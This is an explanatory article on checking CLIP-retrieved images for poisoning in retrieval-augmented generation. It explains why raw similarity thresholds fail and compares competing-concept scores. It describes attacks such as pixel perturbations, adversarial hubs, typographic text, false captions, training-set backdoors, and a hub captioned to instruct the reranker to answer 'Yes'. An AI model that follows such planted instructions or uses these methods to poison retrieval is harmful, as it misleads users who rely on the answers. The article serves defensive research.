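# Checking retrieved images for poisoning with CLIP: why raw similarity fails, and what comparison with competing concepts adds

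## What CLIP similarity measures and how retrieved images are poisoned

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in January 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and training places the vectors of a photograph and a sentence describing it close together. This makes CLIP useful for search. When someone types "a red bicycle", the software returns the stored images whose vectors are closest to the phrase's vector. Many systems then pass those images to another model, which uses them to write an answer.

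Such a system searches a collection called its knowledge base. Outsiders can often add to it, for instance by uploading product photos or posting pictures on websites that the operator copies. An attacker can plant a poisoned image the same way. A poisoned image is one that the system retrieves for a query the image should not answer, or one that answers the query falsely.

### How CLIP compares a text with an image

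Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder is a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, two standard designs for processing images. The text encoder is a Transformer, the design behind most language models. Their outputs can have different numbers of dimensions, so a linear projection maps each one to a shared number, between 512 and 1,024 depending on the version. The last step divides each vector by its length, so every vector has length 1 and two vectors can differ only in direction.

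The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which corresponds to a small angle. The value ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Raw similarity is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for a text and its vector for an image, used alone.

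### The training loss

Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. In a batch of N pairs there are N × N ways to combine an image with a text, and only N of them are real. Training pushes the cosines of the real pairs up and those of the other combinations down. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as one formula:

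$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The vector $x_i$ belongs to image $i$ and $y_i$ to its own text, so $x_i\cdot y_i$ is the raw similarity of a real pair. The number $t$ is a positive multiplier. Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. The left fraction keeps the image fixed and sums over all the texts in the batch, giving the true text's share. The right fraction keeps the text fixed and sums over all the images. This is why the loss is called "two-way" or "symmetric". A share of 1 has a logarithm of 0 and adds nothing to the loss, while an even spread over 32,768 texts gives a loss of about 10.4 for that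 image. The factor in front averages over both directions and all N pairs.

The multiplier $t$ determines how sharply the softmax separates close scores. Its inverse, $1/t$, is the temperature. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which makes $t$ about 14, let training adjust it, and capped $t$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 with three captions. At $t = 14$, the softmax gives them shares of roughly 65, 32 and 4 percent. At $t = 100$, the same cosines give the first caption more than 99 percent. These shares depend only on the gaps between scores, so the loss does not determine the scores' absolute level.

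The scheme also assumes that every other text in the batch is wrong for the image. Zhai and colleagues describe this assumption as usually noisy and imperfect. For example, a batch of 32,768 pictures from the web may well include two sunsets over a beach, each with a caption that fits the other picture too.

CLIP can sort images into classes with the same machinery. The user writes one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the softmax runs over the cosines between the image and those texts. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP can only choose among the options it is given, and their wording matters. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" is a breed of dog in one of their test sets, but without context the text encoder could equally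 treat it as an athlete. In a search, the target concept is the one the query describes, and a competing concept is anything else the image might show instead.

### From the query to the answer

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes how the search works. The system stores a vector for each image in its collection. It encodes the query as a vector, computes the cosine between that vector and each image's vector, sorts the images from highest to lowest cosine, and returns the top $k$.

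In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model uses the retrieved items to generate an answer. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a typical RAG pipeline for answering questions from images and captions in *MM-PoisonRAG*. In the fuller version, CLIP picks the five best image-caption pairs. The system then gives each pair and the question to a reranker, a model that takes images and text together, asks whether the image is relevant, and sorts the pairs by the probability of the answer "Yes". The best one or two go to the generator, which writes the reply. Because so few pairs reach the generator, a single poisoned entry can make up all the retrieved evidence behind an answer.

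Retrievers differ in what they compare. Ha and colleagues rank images by their cosine similarity to the question. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, assume a weighted sum of two cosines, one between the query and the image and the other between the query and the caption. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the query is a photograph with a question attached, and the retriever compares it with whole image-text pairs.

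### Ranking and verification

All of these steps rank stored images by how close they are to the query. Ranking always puts some image first, even when none is correct, so a search for an okapi in a collection of kitchen photographs will still return a kitchen. Verification decides whether a single retrieved image is correct for the query, so it can reject every candidate. It can also accept a bad image or reject a good one, and a system that ranks well may still verify poorly.

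The simplest check accepts an image if its raw similarity to the query, which the system has already computed, is at least some threshold $\theta$. Similarity is already used as a filter elsewhere. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs, consists of pairs that passed a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP. Edemacu and Shokri consider a related check for RAG systems, which compares the image with its own caption and penalises pairs that match poorly.

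The sigmoid loss that Zhai and colleagues proposed for SigLIP is closer in form to verification than CLIP's softmax loss, which involves no yes-or-no decision about a single pair. The sigmoid loss treats each image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no problem and adds a learned offset to the scaled cosine.

### Five ways for an entry to be wrong

An attacker can try to get past such a check with several kinds of material, and a verifier has to handle them in different ways.

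One kind of poisoned image contains an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to the pixels that moves the image's vector where the attacker wants it. A photograph of Buckingham Palace, altered too slightly for a person to notice, might score higher for "the White House" than real photographs of the White House do. The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how to change each pixel to raise the image's cosine similarity with the chosen query, takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues run 1,000 such steps with a limit of 16/255, so no colour value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

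A hub is an item whose vector lies close to the vectors of many unrelated queries, such as an advertisement that comes up for "cars", "food" and "houses" alike. Hubs occur by accident in any space with many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues make one on purpose by averaging the vectors of a sample of queries and perturbing an image until its vector lies near that average. The pixel technique is the same as for a single query, except that the target is the average instead of one query's vector. An attacker can also build a hub for a single topic by sampling only queries about that topic. Ha and colleagues start from random noise and set no limit on the change, so their hub does not resemble a photograph. They give it a caption instructing the reranker to answer "Yes".

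The third case is a plausible image with a false detail, which requires no pixel-level manipulation. Ha and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of the Eiffel Tower, for which the attacker supplies a picture of the tower in red. They used GPT-4 to write a caption based on the wrong answer and the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce a matching picture. The picture does show the Eiffel Tower, so a high CLIP similarity to "Eiffel Tower" is correct. They also test adding a perturbation to the generated picture, so the categories can overlap.

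An attacker can also write misleading words in an image, which OpenAI named a typographic attack. OpenAI showed that CLIP can classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs are added to it. CLIP learns to recognise some text during training, and *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes the weakness to CLIP's reliance on language as the training signal. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that other researchers have traced the effect to specialised components in the later layers of the image encoder, which carry information about the written text into the final vector.

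The last kind of poisoning pairs a genuine image with a false caption, such as an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower with a caption that says the city has repainted it red. Edemacu and Shokri have a language model draft many captions that contain the attacker's claim. They discard those whose similarity to the image falls below a set value, then keep the remaining caption closest to the query. Because the image is unaltered, its raw similarity to the query is the same as before the attack.

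### Poisoning the collection or poisoning the encoder

In all five cases the attacker changes what CLIP searches and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. Older attacks poison the data the encoder learns from. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added a chosen image to the training set several times, each time with a different caption naming the wrong object. The trained model could then misclassify that image. They also made backdoors by pasting a small checkerboard patch onto various training images and captioning them all with one target label, so that adding the patch to any image would later make the model more likely to give it that label. In a training set of 3 million pairs, they found attacks that worked with 300 poisoned images for a backdoor and three for a single target image.

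Backdoors can arise without an attacker. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions, the same public dataset of 3 million pairs, and in a popular open-source CLIP model.

If someone has planted a bad image in the knowledge base, the operator can end the attack by deleting it. Cleaning the collection does not remove a backdoor, however, because the backdoor is in the encoder's weights. It also distorts the scores that a verifier would use.

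### What the attacker knows and controls

Most studies of poisoned collections assume a weak attacker, who can add a few entries, or in some settings edit captions, but cannot read the rest of the knowledge base or change the encoder. The exception is one setting in which Ha and colleagues give the attacker full access to all the models in the pipeline. Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more.

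| Work | What the attacker adds or changes | Access to the retrieval encoder | Knowledge of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One perturbed image or audio clip | A full copy, a substitute model, or repeated queries to the system | A sample of real queries, or of similar ones |
| Ha and colleagues | One image-caption pair per query, or one to five for all queries | None, or full | The questions in the target task |
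| Liu and colleagues | A few image-text pairs per query | None, or full | The exact target queries |
| Edemacu and Shokri | One caption per query, with the image unchanged | None | The target queries |

It is fair to assume that an attacker has full access to CLIP, because many systems use public models, and anyone can download the weights and compute the gradients. Zhang and colleagues add the general principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. An access level of "none" should be read with some caution, because Edemacu and Shokri's method computes similarities to choose a caption, so their attacker needs at least a stand-in for the real encoder.

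Knowledge of the queries is probably the easier part to obtain. Zhang and colleagues use 100 captions out of 25,000 test queries to build a general hub. They also consider an attacker who has only captions from another public dataset. An attacker who targets one question, such as the colour of a famous tower, can guess how people will phrase it.

The attacker may also know about the check. Edemacu and Shokri plan for a defender who compares images with captions, and they make meeting the defender's threshold a condition in their search for a caption. An attacker needs less planning to pass a threshold on raw similarity to the query, because the check tests the same score that gets a perturbed image retrieved.

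## Why one similarity score cannot say that an image is correct

CLIP's training does not give a similarity score such as 0.3 a fixed meaning, because the loss depends on how scores compare with one another. The same threshold may therefore not suit every image and query. Even with a carefully chosen threshold, an image can score high for several concepts at once, and CLIP is better at recognizing which things are in a picture than how they relate.

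### Adding a constant to every similarity

Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, and add the same constant $c$ to every cosine in a batch. The image-to-text fraction in CLIP's loss becomes

$$\frac{e^{t(s_{ii}+c)}}{\sum_j e^{t(s_{ij}+c)}}=\frac{e^{tc}\,e^{t s_{ii}}}{e^{tc}\sum_j e^{t s_{ij}}}=\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ij}}}$$

The factor $e^{tc}$ cancels in both the image-to-text and text-to-image fractions, so cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 give exactly the same loss as 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50.

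Cosines cannot be changed arbitrarily, however, because they have to come from vectors of length 1. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler et al., 2025) gives a construction that rescales and shifts them within this constraint. It multiplies every image and text vector by a factor $\delta$ and appends two coordinates. The first is $\varphi$ for both images and texts, and the second is $\psi$ for images and $-\psi$ for texts. If $\delta^2+\varphi^2+\psi^2=1$, the vectors still have length 1, and a cosine of $s$ between an image and a text becomes $\delta^2 s+\varphi^2-\psi^2$. The paper uses the construction to study SigLIP's loss, but the arithmetic also works for CLIP's.

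Suppose a correct image scores 0.60 and a wrong one 0.20, and take $\delta^2=0.5$. With $\varphi^2=0.5$ and $\psi=0$, the scores become 0.80 and 0.60. With $\varphi=0$ and $\psi^2=0.5$, they become −0.20 and −0.40. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20 in both cases, which doubling $t$ offsets. All three models then have the same loss and rank the same image first. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two images in the original model, but it accepts both in the first variant and rejects both in the second.

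A trained model gives definite scores, so an operator can measure the scores that correct images usually get and set a threshold based on them. That threshold is valid only for images and queries similar to the ones measured.

### Adding a constant to one image

Adding a constant $c_i$ to all of one image's scores does not change the image-to-text half of the loss, because this half compares that image's scores only with each other. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, use this fact to subtract each image's average score from all of its scores without changing the loss. Bangachev and colleagues similarly show that this half of the loss can approach zero when each image has its own threshold, with its own caption scoring above it and all other captions below. The threshold could be 0.2 for one photograph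 and 0.6 for another.

The text-to-image half does react, because it compares different images for the same text. Two images might each score 0.30 with their own caption and 0.10 with the other's. If the second image gains 0.25 on every text, it scores 0.35 with the first image's caption, which is higher than the correct image's 0.30. At $t=100$, the correct image's share for that caption falls from nearly 100 percent to under 1 percent. The loss rises steeply, so training lowers the second image's scores again.

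That correction affects only training images and images similar enough that the encoder represents them in much the same way. An attacker's optimised image was never in a training batch, so no training step has lowered its scores.

Probability theory gives a more precise account of the same limit. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, describe what the similarity $s(x,y)$ between an image $x$ and a text $y$ would measure in a perfectly trained model:

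$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=\frac{e^{t\,s(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is how many times more common the text is with this image than in general. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{t\,s(x,y)}$ over all texts, and it depends on the image. Two images with the same raw similarity can therefore have different ratios. But the matching equation for the text-to-image direction has a $Z(y)$ that depends on the text. By Bayes' rule the two ratios are equal, so $Z(x)$ and $Z(y)$ must be equal for every image and text, which is possible only if both are the same constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states that the best possible score under the two-way loss is the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant. This result applies to images and texts from the training distribution and does not constrain $Z(x)$ for images from outside it.

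Even in that ideal case, the ratio is a poor measure of correctness. According to *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), this type of loss recovers the ratio only up to an unknown factor, so the score does not determine the ratio. The ratio also depends on how common the text is. Since $p(y\mid x)$ cannot exceed 1, a text that makes up one in 100 captions has a ratio of at most 100, while a one-in-a-million text can reach a million. At $t=100$, the difference between these limits corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.09. A correct image for a common phrase could therefore score well below a correct image for a rare one.

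### What SigLIP's offset changes

SigLIP's yes-or-no loss does give the score a level. Its probability for a pair is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

where $b$ is the learned offset. Training raises this number for real pairs and lowers it for all the others. Adding a constant to every cosine now changes every term, and only an opposite change in $b$ can cancel it. Once training ends, $b$ is fixed. Bangachev and colleagues prove that encoders can bring this loss to zero only if a single threshold separates all real pairs from all mismatched ones, for every image at once.

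They also measured how close real models come. Across eight SigLIP models, the average matching pair from ImageNet scored between 0.095 and 0.138, and the average mismatched pair between about −0.04 and 0. The tails of the two distributions are much closer than the averages. In one of the smaller models, 5 percent of matching pairs scored below 0.038 and 5 percent of mismatched pairs scored above 0.018. A threshold of 0.038 would keep 95 percent of the correct images and let through fewer than 5 percent of the wrong ones. These figures do not show how many fewer, but in a collection of 100,000 images it could still be several thousand for each query. The threshold also does not carry over to other SigLIP models. In the largest one, more than 5 percent of mismatched pairs scored above 0.048.

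For a base-size model of SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, Bangachev and colleagues report $t\approx 117.8$ and an offset $b$ of about −12.9, so the formula gives a probability of 50 percent at a cosine of 12.9/117.8, or about 0.11. If the eight older models learned similar values, a cut at 50 percent would reject many correct ImageNet pairs. One likely reason is that matching pairs are very rare in training, an imbalance that Zhai and colleagues account for by starting $b$ at −10. Correct images are much more common among the top five search results, so the training probability is too low for those results.

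*BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify images with SigLIP usually apply a softmax over the candidate classes. This discards the absolute level of the scores, because the offset cancels in the softmax just as a constant does in CLIP.

SigLIP's probability does not protect against optimised images, because it rises whenever the cosine rises. An attacker can therefore follow the same gradient as before. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, attacked SigLIP along with five CLIP encoders. The images altered to match a target in SigLIP gave an outside classifier about as little evidence of the target concept as those made against ordinary CLIP.

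### The modality gap

Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a pattern called the modality gap. Researchers usually measure it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. Mager and colleagues trained a CLIP model further on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and found a distance of 0.88. A linear classifier distinguished image vectors from text vectors with 99.98 percent accuracy. SigLIP also has the gap. Bangachev and colleagues found a flat boundary that separated the two kinds of vector without error in all eight of their models.

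An early explanation for the gap between the two encoders' vectors was that random initialisation places them in different narrow cones, which training never brings together. Mager and colleagues tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and feeding both pictures of handwritten digits, so that no gap existed at first. Training at a temperature of 0.01, the value at which CLIP ends up, opened a gap of 0.75, while training at 0.09 opened a gap of only 0.07. The experiment is small, but it shows that a low temperature can produce a gap even when the starting weights are identical. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes the gap to the loss, in particular to the part that pushes mismatched pairs apart.

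Mager and colleagues explain why CLIP's scores fall in a narrow band, with matching pairs far below 1 and mismatched pairs above 0. No model ranks every pair correctly, and when a wrong caption scores higher than the right one, the training loss is roughly the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. At a low temperature, the loss from such mistakes is large. Training can reduce it by moving all of an image's scores closer to their average, which doesn't change their order.

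The same paper also gives direct evidence that good ranking does not determine how high the similarity scores are. It retrains the same CLIP model on COCO with a loss that sometimes compares images with images and texts with texts.

| Training on COCO | Distance between image and text averages | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.5% |
| Changed loss, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 75.5% |
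| Changed loss, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 75.4% |
| CLIP's loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 47.9% |

The first three models are almost equally good at search, although their vectors are arranged very differently. A measure of the distance between matching vectors fell from 1.38 under CLIP's loss to 0.48 with 50 percent mixing. An operator who replaced the first model with the third would see little change in the search results but would need a new similarity threshold.

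Closing the gap also does not guarantee better scores, as the high-temperature model shows. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which a smaller gap did not always improve performance. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the image and text averages can coincide while matching images and texts remain far apart. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks fairly steadily as either encoder grows, except for a small rise for the two largest image encoders. Switching to a bigger model can therefore change the scores even if the collection stays the same.

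For OpenAI's CLIP, a good match usually scores around 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between the image and text vectors. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. Each work scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and artist, and between 0.03 and 0.20 with those of the others. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the ten titles. *Guernica* scored 0.03 with "The Kiss", lower than the noise scored with any title.

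The artworks are an easy case. Freiberger and colleagues chose them because CLIP had probably seen them in training and because no two look alike. Even so, only 0.07 separates the highest-scoring wrong pair from the lowest-scoring correct pair. No pair in this test scored above 0.33, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to score higher. Freiberger and colleagues optimised a single image for all ten titles, and it scored at least 0.54 with each of them.

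### How one image can match two concepts

A double match occurs when one image scores high for both the target concept and a competing one. Simple geometry shows how much room there is for this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of two texts, each of length 1, with cosine $r$ between them. The vector halfway between them is $m=(a+b)/\lVert a+b\rVert$. Since $\lVert a+b\rVert^2=2+2r$, its cosine with $a$ is

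$$m\cdot a=\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2+2r}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

and its cosine with $b$ is the same. No other vector of length 1 does better on the lower of the two scores. The sum of the two scores is $m\cdot(a+b)$, which is largest when $m$ points in the direction of $a+b$.

The vector halfway between two similar texts with $r=0.8$ scores 0.949 with both. It still scores 0.707 with both when the texts are at a right angle, with $r=0$. Both scores are more than twice the 0.3 that a correct photograph typically gets.

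The argument extends to $n$ texts if every two of them have the same cosine $r$. Their sum has a squared length of $n+n(n-1)r$, and its dot product with any one text is $1+(n-1)r$. Dividing by the length gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

For 100 texts with a pairwise cosine of $r=0.5$, the central vector scores 0.711 with every text. Adding more texts barely lowers this score, which never falls below $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.707. Even for ten unrelated texts with $r=0$, the central vector scores 0.316 with each, slightly more than a typical correct match in CLIP. CLIP's text vectors also occupy a region of their own, so unrelated texts may well have cosines above 0, which would raise the central vector's score further.

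These figures prove that suitable points exist in the vector space, but the image encoder may not map any image to them. The vectors of ordinary photographs lie in the image region, away from those of all the texts. Experiments are needed to find out how close an optimised image can get to a suitable point.

Many images that match two concepts are not poisoned. A photograph of a dog and a cat should score high for both "a dog" and "a cat". A picture of a sofa should match both "sofa" and "couch", whose vectors presumably lie close together. Ambiguous words cause a related problem, because a picture of an athlete can score high for "boxer" when the user wanted the dog.

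In a manufactured double match, the attacker takes a photograph of a dog and changes its pixels until it also scores high for "a cat". Suppose that this image and an unaltered photograph of both animals each score 0.28 for "a dog" and 0.27 for "a cat". A check that uses only the score for "a cat" accepts both. The margin, which compares the two scores, shows that each image matches both concepts almost equally well, but it is the same for both images and so doesn't show which one contains a cat. To distinguish them, someone has to look at what the images show or know which concepts can properly appear together.

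### Objects, attributes and relations

CLIP can also give a wrong image a high score because it compresses the whole image into one vector, which may not preserve which property belongs to which object. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* that two images with the same objects in different layouts can have nearly identical vectors. In the extreme case, a vector that only added up "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" would be the same for a red cube beside a blue sphere as for a blue cube beside a red sphere.

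Prakash and colleagues tested this with 13,244 drawings, each containing three simple shapes in colours drawn from a set of seven. The captions were plain lists such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". CLIP ranked the correct drawing first for at most 3.5 percent of the captions. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.01 percent of the time, so CLIP picks up much of the content, but it confuses pentagons with hexagons and stars with triangles. Flat coloured shapes on a white background are unlike most web photographs, which may make the test harder for CLIP than ordinary searches.

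A second test compared queries about single objects with queries about combinations, using 1,000 computer-generated scenes. A typical combined query was "a photo of a large red rubber sphere and a small blue metallic cube". For single objects, searches with CLIP's text vectors matched the size, colour and material almost perfectly. For several objects, the correct image appeared among the first ten results only 23 percent of the time. When the researchers instead encoded each object separately and averaged the vectors, the rate dropped to 9.4 percent. CLIP's encoding of a full sentence must therefore keep some information about the combination that averaging loses.

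Comparing the scenes object by object raised the rate to 68.2 percent. But this method took the objects in each scene from existing annotations and encoded them as text. The result shows that separate descriptions of the objects are very useful for search, but not that anyone could recover them from CLIP's single image vector.

The weakness helps an attacker who plants a plausible image with a false detail. If a user searches for a red car parked beside a white van, a picture of a white car beside a red van contains all the right objects and colours. Even if the attacker doesn't alter its pixels, the picture may score about as high as a correct photograph, and a threshold high enough to exclude it could exclude the correct photograph too.

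## How scores against competing concepts work, and what they can and cannot catch

A competing-concept score compares an image's similarity to the target concept with its similarity to competing concepts. A picture of a wolf would pass as a husky only if it matched "husky" better than "wolf". Most of these scores come from research on hubs or on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising images that belong to none of a classifier's known classes. Researchers designed them for ordinary images, so not all of them suit a check for poisoned ones.

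### The margin

Let $s(x,t)$ be the cosine between image $x$ and the target concept $t$, and let $C$ be a list of competing concepts. The margin is

$$m(x)=s(x,t)-\max_{c\in C}s(x,c)$$

The system accepts the image if the margin reaches a threshold. If an image's similarity to every text rises by a constant $k$, both terms rise by $k$ and the margin stays the same, so an image that scores high for everything gains no advantage. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) uses a version with several words on each side. It takes the highest cosine with any word for a known class and subtracts the highest cosine with any word for an outside class.

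Margins change with the scale of the scores, so if one model's cosines are all half as large as another's, the operator needs a different threshold. Dividing by the spread of the scores solves this. In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) take an image's similarity to one concept, subtract its mean similarity to many concepts and divide by the standard deviation. They use concepts extracted from other images, but the same calculation works equally well for texts.

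### The softmax share

The second score is the target's softmax share among the listed concepts:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}+\sum_{c\in C}e^{s(x,c)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. With a single competitor the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-m/\tau})$, so the share contains the same information as the margin. At $\tau=0.01$, a margin of 0.05 corresponds to a share of 0.993. With more competitors, the margin depends only on the strongest one, but the share depends on all of them. If 100 competitors all score 0.05 below the target, the margin is still 0.05 but the share falls to 0.60.

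*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses this share in a method called Maximum Concept Matching, which computes the share for every known class and keeps the highest. A low value suggests that the image belongs to none of the classes. Verification has to use the target's share, not the highest share, because otherwise a photograph of a cat would pass a check for "dog" by matching "cat" well.

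Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1 in most experiments. At a temperature this high, the target's share measures how far its similarity is above the average concept's, and one strong competitor barely changes an average over 100 concepts. Suppose a clean image has a similarity of 0.30 to the target, 0.22 to one competitor and 0.20 to the other 98 concepts, while a double match has 0.31 to the target, 0.30 to the same competitor and 0.20 to the rest. At $\tau=0.01$, the target's share is 0.995 for the clean image and 0.73 for the double match. At $\tau=1$, the shares are 0.01104 and 0.01114, so the double match scores slightly higher.

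This suits the problem Ming and colleagues studied. They observed that an image from outside the known classes tends to have similar cosines with all of them, whereas an image from a known class has one cosine that stands out. They also prove that, under an assumption about how even the outside image's cosines are, using the share wrongly accepts no more outside images than using the highest raw cosine, provided the temperature is high enough. In their example with 100 classes, the minimum temperature is about 0.65, so the proof does not cover a temperature of 0.01. The proof also does not rule out a successful attack, because if raw similarity accepts every poisoned image, the share can accept them all too. According to *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023), the temperature needs tuning for each dataset.

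### A large list of negative labels

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with thousands of words that have nothing to do with the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, takes these negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words. With $K$ known classes $y_i$ and $M$ negative labels $n_j$, the score is

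$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s(x,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s(x,y_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s(x,n_j)/\tau}}$$

The method uses 10,000 negative labels and a temperature of 0.01. The numerator adds up the terms for all the known classes, so the score stays high when CLIP mistakes a husky for an Alaskan malamute. This is sensible if both breeds are known classes and the only question is whether the image belongs to any known class. To verify an answer to the query "husky", an operator would keep only "husky" and its synonyms in the numerator and move "malamute" to the denominator.

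Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list with a simplified score that counts how many negative labels an image matches. Suppose images from known classes match each label with a probability of 1 percent, and other images with a probability of 2 percent. With 100 labels, the expected counts are 1 and 2, and chance variation of about 1 can hide the difference. With 10,000 labels, the expected counts are 100 and 200, and the typical variation is only about 10 and 14. This calculation assumes that the labels are independent, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge becomes less accurate as the list grows and its words overlap in meaning. An attacker can also optimise an image until it matches fewer negative labels than an ordinary image from outside the known classes would.

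A longer list also makes it more likely that a correct image matches some label by accident. To limit this effect, Jiang and colleagues divide the labels into 100 groups, compute the score in each group and average the results. Suppose a correct image has a similarity of 0.30 to the target and 0.32 to one stray label, and its similarities to the other labels are too low to matter. Without groups, its score is 0.12. With groups, 99 scores are close to 1 and one is 0.12, so the average is 0.99. But a double match whose competing concept appears in only one group would also score about 0.99, because averaging dilutes the effect of a real competitor in the same way.

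### Querybank normalisation

The last score compares an image with other queries that people might type. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, designed it to stop natural hubs from crowding out correct results. The operator stores a bank of $N$ typical queries $b_i$ and computes

$$\eta(x,q)=\frac{e^{\beta s(x,q)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta s(x,b_i)}}$$

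where $q$ is the user's query and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. As in CLIP's loss, a constant added to all of the image's similarities cancels. If the bank contains $q$, this is the softmax share of $q$ among the stored queries. Otherwise it can exceed 1.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ puts the score back on the scale of cosines. If $\beta=100$ and the image has the same cosine $h$ with each of 100 bank queries, the result is $s(x,q)-h-0.046$. A clean image with a cosine of 0.30 for the user's query and 0.12 for the bank queries gets 0.134. A general hub with a cosine of 0.45 for every query gets −0.046. A hub built for one topic might have 0.45 for the user's query but only 0.12 for a bank that does not cover that topic, which gives it 0.284, more than the clean image. Zhang and colleagues also found in experiments that the method pushed general hubs down the ranking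 but did much less against hubs for a single concept.

Bogolin and colleagues also warn that a bank which covers the collection poorly can make search worse than no correction. They therefore apply the formula only when the top result for the user's query also ranks high for some query in the bank, and use raw cosines otherwise. This works for ranking because all the images for one query are scored the same way. But scores can switch between two scales from one query to the next, so a single threshold would not work for verification.

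Cross-Domain Similarity Local Scaling, an older alternative that Bogolin and colleagues describe, removes only part of a hub's advantage. It doubles the image's cosine with the query, then subtracts the query's average cosine with its closest images and the image's average cosine with its closest bank queries. If an image's cosine rises by 0.10 on every query, the doubled term rises by 0.20 and the image's average rises by 0.10, so roughly half of the 0.20 remains.

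Zhang and colleagues point out that the bank also needs upkeep, because the operator has to compare every new image with the stored queries. If the operator does this only periodically, a newly planted hub goes uncorrected until the next update.

### Five images with invented scores

The scores below are invented to show how the checks differ. Each image has one target concept and one competing concept. The raw threshold is 0.28, the margin threshold is 0.05 and the temperature is 0.01.

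| Image | Target | Competitor | Margin | Share | Raw check | Margin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.9997 | Accept | Accept |
| Double match made by an attacker | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.73 | Accept | Reject |
| Hub | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Accept | Reject |
| Image optimised for the target alone | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.33 | Near 1 | Accept | Accept |
| Honest photograph of both things | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.73 | Accept | Reject |

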